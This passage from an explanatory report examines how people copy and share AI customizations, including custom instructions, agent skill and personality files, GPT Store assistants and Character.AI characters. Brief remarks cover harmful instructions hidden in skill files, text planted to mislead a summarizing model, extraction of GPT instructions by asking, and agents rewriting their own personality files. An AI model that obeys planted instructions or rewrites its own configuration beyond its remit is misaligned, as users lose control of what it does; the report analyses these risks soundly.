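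The confirmed failures often involved complicated instructions. One user wanted short answers to questions in brackets and full answers to all others, but GPT-5 Chat sometimes gave full answers to both. Newer models may do better, but the elaborate instructions that look most expert on a forum may still be the ones that a model follows least reliably.

### Why a beginner may not notice

A user can easily check whether Chen's five bold questions appear at the end of an answer, but checking some of the other lines requires knowledge that the user lacks. To notice that ChatGPT should have said "I don't know", they have to realise that its answer is wrong, and to notice a missing perspective, they have to know that it exists. A beginner who sees the bold questions may reasonably conclude that ChatGPT is following the whole list.

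Chance makes it harder to tell whether an instruction works. Suppose a model follows an instruction in 80% of its answers. Someone who checks three answers has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of seeing no failures. If another instruction has no effect, but the model already behaves as requested 70% of the time by default, the user has a 34% chance of seeing three successes, which they could wrongly credit to the instruction.

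To test a copied instruction fairly, a user would ask the assistant the same questions several times with the instruction and several times without it. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in 2023 that beginners seldom do this. In *PatchLens* (2026), people who had followed a tutorial on the inner workings of language models then wrote their own test prompts, reusing the tutorial's question forms with new content. The researchers suggest that beginners may be willing to experiment but lack a template to vary. Someone who shares an instruction could provide one by posting a few test questions and describing how the answers should change.

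*PEDAL* (2026) proposes a more formal system for prompts used in science teaching and research. Each prompt would have a permanent identifier, a version history and statistical evidence of how well it works. Offscript could produce some of this evidence automatically, but running it takes programming experience. Clark and colleagues therefore urge companies to build similar tests into their products.

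Libraries can also help people improve what they copy. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) describes an earlier system called PromptHive, in which teachers wrote prompts for generating homework hints and could see and build on each other's work. This helped them write more effective and creative prompts. However, these teachers shared a task, unlike users of a general forum.

Reuse may not be very common even among professionals. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) reports a survey of people in software engineering in which 11% said they reused prompts regularly and 46% said they never did. The survey asked about prompts for particular tasks. Custom instructions need copying only once, so more people might copy them, but they would first have to look for them.

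### Files that configure an AI agent

People who use AI agents can share whole files that the agent reads before it starts work.

| Kind | Common file name | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Project instructions | AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Commands to run, coding style, layout of the project |
| Personality | SOUL.md | Traits, manner, limits |
| Skill | SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts | Steps for one kind of task |

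A project instruction file saves everyone working on a piece of software from explaining the same rules to the AI in each session. It can be short. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes a biology program whose file has 21 lines on commands, style and folders. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file.

In that study, agents followed the files well and did more testing and exploring, but they did not solve significantly more problems. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness in three projects, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. The files can still be useful when they don't improve correctness, for example to a team that wants the agent to write its comments in Portuguese.

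Personality files are closer to ChatGPT's presets, except that anyone can write one. OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use other software and services, keeps its agent's personality in SOUL.md. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this file holds "core truths", personality traits and safety boundaries. The sample file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which imitates OpenClaw's format, describes an agent that is curious, easily bored and allowed to swear. The agent should also hold strong opinions and "stop hedging everything". Someone who copies the file for its humour will therefore also get firmer verdicts, possibly on care homes as well as films. The file doesn't specify which opinions the agent should hold, so the underlying model will supply them.

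A copied personality can also change after installation, because an agent with permission to edit its own files may rewrite it. In an experiment for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave agents different SOUL.md files and withheld this permission to keep their personalities from changing. A user who doesn't know about the permission could end up with a personality that neither they nor the file's author wrote.

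### Two million skills, mostly for programmers

A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet. At the start, the agent reads only each skill's name and description, and it opens the rest when a task seems to match. Once someone installs a skill, they don't have to remember to use it.

The number of shared skills has grown quickly. For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), researchers collected 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after skills appeared in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counts more than two million listings on one marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier.

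These totals exaggerate how much choice users have. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) began with 124,425 listings from two marketplaces. They kept 37,596 after removing incomplete entries, those with fewer than 100 downloads, those not in English and exact duplicates. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) found that fewer than half of the English-language skills in another marketplace reached ten downloads a week. Many listed skills therefore have few users, though these thresholds don't show how much of all use goes to a few popular skills.

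The supply of skill files is also uneven. For *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 138,133 distinct skill files from 20,556 public repositories, the online folders where programmers keep projects. One repository contained about an eighth of the files, while nearly half of the repositories contained just one each. Over half of the files dealt with debugging. On the marketplace in *From Anatomy to Smells*, about 93% of skills were in English. Someone who speaks little English and wants help with letters to the council will find far less to copy than an English-speaking programmer.

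Zhang and colleagues' automatic checks found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files. Many defects were minor, such as a heading that merely repeats the skill's name. In 52.3% of files, the description didn't explain when to use the skill, which is more serious because the agent relies on the description to choose a skill. In a simple search test, a faulty description was a modest disadvantage, with the right skill coming first 82.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% when the description was sound.

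### Copies that miss later improvements

Most people who copy a skill appear to leave it as it is. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) traced 2,462 skills in people's own projects back to a public source. Three quarters were almost word-for-word copies, and fewer than half changed at all afterwards. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) concludes instead that people rarely adopt a skill unchanged, but it examined 1,126 cases of adaptation, which are better evidence of how people adapt skills than of how many leave them unchanged.

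Unedited copies often go out of date. Of the copies that nobody edited, 40.2% came from a source that its maintainers later updated. *Skill Constellations* (2026) found that only 20.9% of copies incorporated a later edit to their source. Copied program code is updated more often, with between 47% and 84% of security fixes incorporated, although a security fix is a more urgent reason to update.

Project Athena's staff faced the same choice between copying a file and linking to it, but they often knew whose file they had copied. Skill marketplaces don't record which listings are copies of others, so a user may not know that a better version exists.

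### Do shared skills improve results?

Good skills can help agents a lot. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that experts had prepared. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with the skills. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Success rates rose by 28.8 points on science tasks and 12.6 points on office tasks.

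An ordinary user should expect a smaller benefit. In that study, each task came with suitable skills, and the researchers had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. When they asked three agents to write their own skills before starting work, success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, partly because the agents wrote confident but mistaken instructions. So a user couldn't expect the same benefit from asking the agent to write a skill.

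Cheng and colleagues' test was closer to what happens when someone searches a marketplace. For 23 of the same tasks, they used a language model to rank relevant marketplace skills, then ran each task three times with each of the top five, making 69 attempts per option.

| Model and agent software | Successes without a skill | With the top-ranked marketplace skill | With the test's own skill |
|---|---|---|---|
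| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 25 | 29 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 20 | 28 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The top-ranked skill helped the two stronger models and slightly hurt the weakest, though a difference of two attempts could easily be luck. In a larger comparison on all 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 37% of tasks. With only three attempts each, chance must account for part of this too, but an exam-scheduling task shows how a skill can do harm. Without a skill, DeepSeek's model in Codex succeeded all three times, once using approximate methods. With the skills, which recommended an exact mathematical method, the model ran out of time on all three attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills, and in one attempt it switched methods when the exact one failed.

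Skills also widened the gap between these models, though both gained. In OpenCode, GPT-5.5 led Qwen by 10.7 points without skills and by 19.2 points with them, so people who can only afford a weaker model may get less from the same free file. Li and colleagues' results make this pattern less certain. Their weakest model gained the least, but GLM 5.1, a middling model, gained the most, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points.

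These tests all measure whether an agent completes a task, so they are little help to someone who wants to know whether a file reflects their tastes or values.

### Who can check a file before installing it?

A careful reader can review Chen's 13 lines in a few minutes and delete any they dislike. But the median skill in Zhang and colleagues' collection has 687 words, and *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* reports that 78% of skills contain code. Imported files can also contain harmful instructions, which an agent may follow without the user noticing.

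Reading the code isn't enough, either. One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks was to tidy up medical laboratory results. The top-ranked skill could convert measurements between units only if the user already knew both units, but the agent had to work them out. A lower-ranked skill covered that step. A programmer might follow the code and still miss this gap, which a laboratory technician could spot from a plain description even though they might not follow the code.

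Marketplaces could take on some of this work. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that two of the largest apply different checks before publication, so their listings don't offer the same assurance. With two million listings, most review has to be automatic. Software can find a missing description or a password left in a file, and it can compare skills more closely than a beginner would. Cheng and colleagues had a language model split each task into separate operations and rank the skills by how many they supported. The new first choices succeeded three or four more times in 69 attempts, a small gain that required no expertise from the user.

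A publisher can sign a file by attaching a cryptographic code, which lets others confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't show that the file works, and it is most useful to people who already know which publishers to trust. A newcomer would probably rely on download counts or store rankings instead.

Plain-language summaries are better suited to revealing an author's preferences. For Chen's merged instruction, a summary might read, "ChatGPT will treat you as an expert, won't suggest that you see a professional, and will add five questions to every answer." Anyone can quickly decide whether they want that. But an author who writes the summary might leave out the least attractive lines, and a language model might miss some or produce a false summary because of text planted in the file. The safest source is a person who has tried the file and has no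 stake in it. Where a group has similar needs, one member can do this for everybody, as the gardeners in Gantt and Nardi's study did with macros.

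## Custom GPTs and the GPT Store

The maker of a custom GPT has already set up its instructions, so other people can open it and start typing. Someone who finds instructions on a forum still has to read them, paste them into the right place and hope that they suit the model. The GPT Store is OpenAI's public catalogue of custom GPTs.

### What goes into a custom GPT

A custom GPT runs on the same models as ordinary ChatGPT. The table lists the parts described in OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, using an invented helper for people who look after an elderly parent as an example.

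| Part | What the maker supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | A title and summary for search results | "Care planner: practical help for families" |
| Instructions | Behaviour, tone, goals and limits | Ask what the parent wants before comparing options |
| Conversation starters | Sample questions for new users | "What should I ask when I visit a care home?" |
| Knowledge | Reference files | The council's guide to paying for care |
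| Capabilities | Tools such as web search or image generation | Web search, to look up local homes |
| Apps or actions | A link to outside services | A calendar for planning visits |

Makers don't need to know how to program. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* describes two ways to build a GPT. In the conversational builder, the maker explains what the assistant is for and ChatGPT drafts the settings. In the configuration view, the maker fills in each field directly and can attach up to 20 files. Makers can try questions in a preview and restore an earlier version if a change goes wrong.

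A maker with the right permissions can share the result with particular people, with colleagues, with anyone who has the link, or with the public in the store. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the store for *A First Look at GPT Apps*, OpenAI did not review GPTs before release. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who collected skill files.)

The store shows visitors a GPT's description and conversation starters, but not its instructions. A daughter who opens the care planner may therefore not realise that its maker decided to put her father's wishes ahead of her own. She could probably find out by asking the GPT. In early 2024, Zhang and colleagues obtained the instructions of nearly 90% of the leading GPTs they could open, just by asking for them in the chat. But she would have to think to ask, and some makers tell their GPTs to refuse.

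According to OpenAI, GPTs also don't use the user's saved memory or custom instructions, and every conversation starts afresh. Suppose a man has told ChatGPT to assume he will look after his mother at home. When he opens a popular retirement planner, that instruction no longer applies, and the planner may assume he will work full-time until he is 67. He can repeat the instruction in each conversation if he notices it is missing. People who have customized ChatGPT must therefore choose between the maker's version and their own, while people who have never customized anything lose nothing by opening a GPT.

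### From launch to planned retirement

OpenAI announced custom GPTs at its developer conference on 6 November 2023. At first, only people who paid for ChatGPT Plus could build or use them. BGR reported that OpenAI had postponed the store while sign-ups for Plus were closed, so some people who wanted to make a GPT could not pay for the access they needed. The store opened on 10 January 2024. OpenAI was also phasing out plugins, which were add-ons that outside developers had built for ChatGPT. Gizmodo quoted developers who thought plugins were better than GPTs.

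In 2026 OpenAI began replacing GPTs with a new product, also called plugins. In April it introduced "workspace agents" as successors to GPTs for organizations. VentureBeat, citing sources at the company, reported that individuals could keep using their GPTs for the foreseeable future. By 18 August, people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish new GPTs, according to an OpenAI help page quoted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on the company's forum. On 11 September, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that it planned to retire GPTs altogether. The plan covers all ChatGPT accounts, although OpenAI's overview of GPTs gives a retirement date only for Enterprise customers.

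| Account, 1 November 2026 | Use existing GPTs | Edit one's own | Create new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, free or paid | Yes | With an eligible subscription | No |
| Business and Edu | If the workspace allows it | If the workspace allows it | If the workspace allows it |
| Enterprise | Until 11 December 2026 in most cases | Until migration or retirement | No, since 26 October |

Some Enterprise customers, including those covered by FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for online services, have until 11 February 2027. FedRAMP customers can still create GPTs.

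A plugin, in the new sense, combines reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. OpenAI offers to help makers turn their GPTs into plugins. This does little for people who use a GPT whose maker is inactive, because they cannot convert it themselves. In organizations, administrators can decide for each role whether a plugin is available, installed or disabled, so some of the tools employees can use now depend on their employer rather than on strangers.

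In late 2026, anyone with an account can still use the GPT Store, but ordinary users can no longer add to it. Most research on the store dates from 2024, when it was new and growing quickly.

### Millions of GPTs, but few conversations with most of them

OpenAI reported a total of more than three million GPTs in January 2024, but the largest independent directory that Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* listed only 798,000 on 28 March 2024. They suggest that many of the rest were private. A GPT that someone made for their own recipes and never shared would count towards the three million but wouldn't give anyone else more choice.

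*GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) analysed 334,348 GPTs that a web crawler had found, the newest from 20 January 2024. About 131,000 authors had made them. Most must have made only one or a few, but ten had each submitted more than a thousand. Only 28.5% of the GPTs had been used for more than ten conversations, so most were probably experiments that hardly anyone else tried.

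Zhang and colleagues followed two independent directories of GPTs for ten months. The numbers of listed GPTs and makers rose until May 2024, then levelled off until the study ended in October. User interest kept rising even after the numbers levelled off.

Even so, GPTs were a small part of ChatGPT. Similarweb, which sells estimates of website traffic, put them at 2.7% of visits before the store opened, using figures that ran to 2 January 2024. This estimate was based on an average of 42.8 million visits a month to custom GPTs in November and December 2023, which implies about 1.6 billion monthly visits to ChatGPT as a whole. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Traffic up 13% YoY, Nearly Matching 2023 Peak* gives 56.5 million out of 1.77 billion visits for March 2024, or about 3.2%.

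These figures are commercial estimates, not OpenAI's records, and they count visits, which can contain any number of questions. They also understate interest among people who had access to GPTs. If Plus subscribers made a fifth of all visits in late 2023, for example, 2.7% of all visits would be 13.5% of theirs. OpenAI later opened GPTs to everyone with an account, so the early figures are a poor guide to how widely people use them in 2026.

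Neither the traffic estimates nor the store studies show who these users were, so they do not establish whether GPTs reached less-skilled people.

### How unequal was the use?

Zhao and colleagues found that 12 GPTs accounted for about 33.7% of conversations in their data. They describe these as 0.36% of the GPTs, but 12 out of 334,348 is 0.0036%, so the printed percentage is probably an error. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the top 1% of GPTs received 90% of daily use, and more than 80% of GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations.

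A simple model helps to show what such figures mean. Suppose there are 100,000 assistants and that use is proportional to 1/rank. The second most popular assistant then gets half as much use as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. The share that goes to the top *k* assistants is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000).

The sum on the right is about 12.09. For the top 10, the sum on the left is 2.93, which gives them about 24% of all use. For the top 1,000, it is 7.49, which gives them about 62%.

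These numbers come from a model, and use in the actual store seems to have been even more unequal. In the model, the top 1,000 of the 100,000 assistants (1%) receive 62% of use, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the top 1% received 90%. The model's figure rises to 90% if use is proportional to 1/rank^1.27 instead.

| Share of use in the model | 1/rank | 1/rank^1.27 |
|---|---|---|
| The most popular assistant | 8% | 24% |
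| Top 10 | 24% | 57% |
| Top 1,000 | 62% | 90% |
| The other 99,000 | 38% | 10% |

With 334,348 assistants, the top 12 would receive about 23% of use in the milder version and 58% in the steeper one. Zhao and colleagues' figure lies between the two. The two studies counted different listings at different times, so one curve need not fit both.

Unequal use is a problem when people want different things but end up with the same few assistants because they can't find the others or don't know they exist. If most people who want to make a picture need the same thing, there's no harm in them all using the same image generator.

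### What a visitor to the store could see

During Zhang and colleagues' study, OpenAI's store displayed the top 16 GPTs in each of seven categories, or 112 in total. One independent directory listed more than 460,000 GPTs in October 2024, so fewer than one in 4,000 could have appeared there. People could reach the others through a direct link or by searching, but a search returned only about ten results.

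Su and colleagues tried to explain why the store features some GPTs, but they defined a featured GPT as one of the 500 with the most conversations. Their findings are therefore about popularity and do not show how OpenAI chooses which GPTs to feature.

Among heavily used GPTs, average rating is almost unrelated to amount of use. Su and colleagues took the 1,000 most-used GPTs in each of eight categories, including "Other", and kept those with more than ten ratings. They compared the number of conversations with the average rating using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, depending on the category.

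Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 for what looks like the same comparison. The most likely explanation is that they counted unrated GPTs as having a score of zero. Popular GPTs are more likely to have been rated, so this would produce a positive correlation even if users rated popular and unpopular GPTs equally well. Su and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to whether people used higher-rated GPTs more.

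Nearly 91% of the GPTs in Zhao and colleagues' data had no ratings, and the rest averaged a high 4.13 out of 5. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) later re-examined a random 5% of the same collection. Total conversations in the sample had grown from 2.5 million to 18 million since March 2024, but reviews had only risen from about 52,000 to 119,000, so the number of reviews per thousand conversations fell from roughly 21 to fewer than seven. A few popular GPTs can account for most of the conversations in a sample like this, so the growth does not mean that the typical GPT had become more popular.

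Recent updates were more closely linked to use. Su and colleagues divided the time since a GPT's last update by its age. A GPT created 100 days ago and last updated 25 days ago scores 0.25, and one never updated scores 1. The average scores for the 100 most-used GPTs in each category ranged from 0.25 to 0.55, compared with 0.83 to 0.96 for GPTs with fewer than 20 conversations. Improvements may attract users, but makers also have more reason to update a GPT that people use, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

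Zhang and colleagues found that only 25% of GPTs had received any update. A lack of updates hardly matters for a GPT that converts cups to grams, but the invented care planner would need a new guide whenever the council changed its rules on paying for care. A beginner would find it hard to notice that the guide was out of date.

Names and descriptions did little to help users tell GPTs apart. Zhang and colleagues searched the store for 10,000 popular GPTs and found that more than 700 had at least one counterpart with the same name and an almost identical description. In over three quarters of these cases, the conversation counts differed by fewer than 100, so users could not rely on popularity to choose between them either. On one day in March 2024, the GPTs ranked third and eighth in one category had the same instructions.

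Some of the near-copies came from a single maker who had changed a detail, such as the language the GPT translates into. Zhang and colleagues attribute these near-copies to the lack of a simple control for such details. With a control like the editable values in EuroPARC's Buttons, the maker could have published one translator and let users set the language. Instead, the maker published a separate GPT for each language, which made the catalogue longer but not more varied.

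### GPTs that change or disappear

The list of most-used GPTs changed quickly. Zhang and colleagues recorded the top 500 every week from March 2024. After nine weeks, 317 GPTs had been on every list, and after 21 weeks, only 196 had.

GPTs also changed while people were using them. At least 57 of the 317 received new instructions during those nine weeks. OpenAI can change them too, because when it withdraws a model, it moves the GPTs that ran on it to a similar one. Staff at Project Athena could avoid such changes by keeping a copy of a colleague's file, but it is harder for users to copy a GPT. They can often get it to repeat its instructions and save those, but the maker's reference files are more difficult to get. Zhang and colleagues retrieved the contents of such files from only about 13% of the leading GPTs that had any.

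Other GPTs disappeared completely. When Zhang and colleagues tried to open 10,000 leading GPTs in February 2024, 2,294 were no longer public. In Ogundoyin and colleagues' sample, 1,813 of 16,717, or 11%, were gone when they checked again later. Makers may have deleted these GPTs or made them private, or OpenAI may have removed them for breaking its rules. In each case, people who relied on one go back to the default, as those who had chosen "Nerdy" did, unless they can find a replacement.

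### Popularity as a matter of luck

Visitors had few ways to compare GPTs besides conversation counts. A high count is a reasonable clue to quality, since people tend to abandon an assistant that doesn't work. But if visitors choose GPTs that already have high counts, an early lead can grow regardless of quality.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), known as the Music Lab experiment. Their 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could play any of 48 songs by little-known bands, rate it and download it for free.

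The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the social condition, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split the social group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. Every world had the same songs and similar listeners, so any large difference between the worlds had to come from people influencing each other.

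Visible download counts made success more unequal. In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than in the independent condition, and the unpopular ones took a smaller share. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then with the songs listed in order of downloads. Inequality was greater with the ordered list.

Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. The best songs rarely failed in the social worlds and the worst rarely succeeded, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one social world and 40th in another.

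Chance can have such an effect even when two assistants are equally good. Suppose each has had one conversation, and every new user chooses one with probability proportional to its conversation count. After many users, either assistant's share of the conversations is equally likely to be any number between 0% and 100%. There is therefore a 50% chance that one of them ends up with more than three quarters of the conversations.

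Real users aren't that easily led, and the store differs from Music Lab. A listener can tell within a minute whether they enjoy a song, but someone who uses a tax helper may never find out that it gave them a wrong answer, so they are more tempted to trust the crowd. The store also listed thousands of times more items than Music Lab's 48 songs, so visitors depended more on its ranking.

Other differences would weaken the effect. Many people come to the store for a specific task, and someone who needs help with Portuguese verbs won't choose an image generator because it is popular. Some arrive through a link from a teacher or a friend and never see the ranking. Companies can promote their own GPTs, whereas the bands in Music Lab had no marketing. Money and technical skill may also matter. In Zhao and colleagues' data, seven of the top 12 GPTs used actions, compared with 3% of GPTs overall.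 Actions require the maker to connect the GPT to an outside service.

The experiment therefore makes it likely that visible counts increased inequality in the store, but it does not show by how much. The role of luck in which GPTs succeeded is even harder to judge, because the GPT Store has only one history, whereas Salganik and colleagues could compare eight histories of the same songs.

OpenAI could have run a similar test by hiding conversation counts from some visitors or showing them the GPTs in a different order. A follow-up to Music Lab suggests that the order can mislead people. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the chart partway through, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

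### One maker, many beginners

The best argument for a store is that it lets many people use one person's skilled work. Suppose a social worker spends ten hours writing and testing the care planner and 5,000 families use it, which comes to about seven seconds of work per family. None of the families has to know what a good instruction looks like, and a family with weak English could benefit as much as a family of lawyers. Because the lawyers could have written something similar themselves, the planner would also narrow the gap between the two families.

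A store can also serve rare tastes. A platform has little reason to write a preset for Welsh-speaking beekeepers, but one of them might make a GPT for the others. In the milder version of the model, the 99,000 assistants outside the top 1,000 together receive 38% of all use. In the steeper version they receive only 10%, but those conversations may still matter a great deal to users who find nothing else in the catalogue that suits them.

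All this depends on people finding the right GPT. An experienced user can try several search terms, ask three GPTs the same test question and notice that one has invented a regulation. If none is good enough, they can go back to ordinary ChatGPT and write their own instructions. A beginner is more likely to open the first result or the one with the highest count. Ranking therefore probably has the most influence on beginners, whom the store could help most, though none of the store studies compares them with experienced users.

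Language is another obstacle. About 87% of the GPTs in Zhao and colleagues' data had descriptions or conversation starters mainly in English, and the next most common language, Spanish, accounted for 2.5%. The underlying model can answer in many languages, so a Polish speaker may do well with a GPT that has an English description, but to find it they need to know some English or think to search in English.

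People never had equal access to making GPTs either. At first, they needed a paid subscription, and in 2026 OpenAI stopped letting personal accounts create GPTs. A Welsh-speaking beekeeper who wants to make one now needs an eligible workplace or university account, or has to learn to make a plugin. This hurts people with rare tastes more than others, because there is already plenty to choose from for popular tasks.

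A curated list would help beginners more than a longer catalogue. A library, a carers' charity or a teachers' association could test a few GPTs for its members and link to them directly, bypassing the store's ranking. Members would rely on the organization's judgment instead of OpenAI's, but the organization would know more about their needs, and they could ask why it chose one GPT over another.

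### Different tasks or different values?

In principle, a custom GPT can differ from ordinary ChatGPT in far more than tone. Its maker's instructions carry a developer's authority, so they can explicitly tell the model to argue from one standpoint or to put family duty before career, which none of ChatGPT's presets does.

The store's categories show little of that freedom. The first column of figures below is from Zhao and colleagues' collection. The other two are from Su and colleagues, who recorded the 500 most-used GPTs from 9 to 15 March 2024.

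| Category | GPTs in the collection | Average number in the top 500 | Average conversations per GPT in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 20,474 | 48 | 29,000 |
| Education | 19,572 | 70 | 21,000 |
| Productivity | 18,588 | 97 | 69,000 |
| Research | 12,159 | 67 | 90,000 |
| Writing | 9,813 | 61 | 66,000 |
| Programming | 8,288 | 57 | 51,000 |
| DALL·E (images) | 4,639 | 56 | 128,000 |
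| Other | 88,276 | 33 | 13,000 |
| None | 152,539 | – | – |

Nearly all the named categories describe a kind of work. Only "Lifestyle" is an obvious place for an assistant that helps people decide how to live. It had the most GPTs, but supplied fewer of the top 500 than any other named category. Su and colleagues criticize OpenAI's categories for leaving out everyday needs such as health, travel and finance, and for naming one category after DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, instead of what people do with it. Independent directories had more categories, up to 48, but these were mostly finer divisions of the same kind, such as "Legal Drafting" and "Fitness Coaching". One directory's "Character & Roleplay" category was closer to the characters on companion platforms.

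Categories are weak evidence of what GPTs contain. In Zhao and colleagues' collection, 72% were in "Other" or had no category, and some of these may have had instructions expressing strong views about family, money or faith. Some makers start from a set of values, as religious communities have done with their own assistants. Neither study classified GPTs by the values in their instructions, so the number built around a set of values is unknown. The categories do show that visitors could browse by task but not by outlook.

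Instructions for a task can still reflect values. Suppose two makers each publish a household budget planner. One might tell the model to treat money sent to relatives abroad as optional spending, to be cut before savings, while the other tells it to treat that money as a fixed cost, like rent. Both planners would appear under "Productivity" or "Lifestyle" with much the same description, and a user who sends money to her parents each month could get the first one simply because it had more conversations.

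She might accept its advice as ordinary financial good sense. If she objected, she could correct it in the conversation, provided the maker's instructions allowed it. But the maker could have helped her choose beforehand by adding one line to the description, such as "treats support for relatives as essential". She could understand that line without technical knowledge, and she could search for the words.

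## Ready-made characters on companion platforms

On companion platforms, people chat with characters for company or entertainment. They choose a personality and often a relationship, whereas visitors to the GPT Store can browse by task. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded one widely used platform, Character.AI, in 2021. Users write the characters, and the company supplies the language model that plays them. These characters can be jealous, timid or devoted, so the platform seems to offer a far wider range of personalities than ChatGPT's menu.

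### How a character is made

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields in Character.AI's creation form. Only the name and greeting are compulsory. The table uses an invented great-aunt as an example.

| Field | Maximum length in characters | Example | Can other users see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | Aunt Rosa | Yes |
| Tagline | 50 | "Sit down, you look thin" | Yes |
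| Description | 500 | A blunt great-aunt who raised six children | Yes |
| Greeting | 4,096 | Rosa pours coffee and asks when you last rang your father | Yes, it opens the chat |
| Definition | 32,000 | Her life story, rules of behaviour and sample dialogue | Unless the creator hides it |

The creator can add up to five tags, which sort the character into categories. The character is public by default, but the creator can make it private or available only by link. Other users can copy the text they see into a character of their own, but they can't edit the original.

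Creators use the definition to teach the model by example, as the technology site Techopedia explains. Suppose Rosa's creator writes a sample exchange in which the user mentions a care home and Rosa asks who will bring him his coffee there. The exchange gives Rosa a view of family duty that the word "blunt" would not have conveyed. If the creator hides the definition, the user discovers this view only when the subject comes up.

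Even creators can't be sure how the model will combine the fields. Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character, each with an age in a single field, and asked how old it was. The model gave the right age 39 times and declined to answer once, so it reads every field. They then made 50 copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently took priority, and the more ages they entered, the more often the model gave an age that wasn't in any field.

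A character card is a portable file, often a picture with embedded text, that holds a character's name, description, greeting, sample dialogue and tags. People load cards into programs such as SillyTavern, where they can read and change every field and choose which model generates the character's replies. This gives them more control than a Character.AI page does. But they have to install the program and connect it to a model, which a beginner may find harder than describing the character they want.

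### How many users make characters?

Kieserman and colleagues cite figures of over 20 million active users and 18 million characters for Character.AI. They collected 5.76 million characters made by 337,863 people, or about 17 per person. At that rate, about 1.1 million people would have made all 18 million, equal to roughly 5% of the number of active users. The real number of creators is probably higher, because the researchers' method tends to find prolific creators. They started from a list that favoured popular characters, then added everything else those characters' creators had published.

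Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, give a very different impression. Most of the 1.27 million users in their data had made at least one character, and the median was two. But they built their sample by starting with creators featured on the homepage, then adding the people those creators followed, and so on. Users who only chat with other people's characters give others little reason to follow them, so this method would mostly have missed them. The two samples don't give a reliable ratio of creators to users.

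*I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better clue. It reports a survey of 1,071 people in Britain and the United States who had used "social AI", a term the researchers apply to ChatGPT as well as to companion apps. The researchers asked whether they had customized an AI companion in a lasting way, for instance with custom instructions or by creating a GPT or a character. Only 213 (20%) said yes, and 16 of those had misunderstood the question. The participants came from Prolific, a paid research site, and are probably more comfortable with software than most people, so the share among all users may be even lower.

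Use is even more concentrated than creation. In Lee and Joseph's data, 1.6% of characters accounted for over 80% of interactions. The median character had 373 chats, while the most popular, a villain called Scaramouche, had 457 million. Each of the ten most-followed creators had made between 100 and 700 characters, with a combined total of between 216 million and almost a billion chats.

People also come across characters without searching for them. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, describes emails to users from new characters and active sharing of characters and funny conversations on TikTok. Lee and Joseph found that some creators publish announcements as characters, with greetings that invite requests. A user who can't write a good character can therefore ask someone who can, much as Athena's staff turned to a translator, but a creator with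 200,000 followers can't know many of them.

### What popular characters are like

Kieserman and colleagues compared 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters with 1,000 chosen at random.

| What the creator's text sets up | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship, or a hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| A clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
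| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
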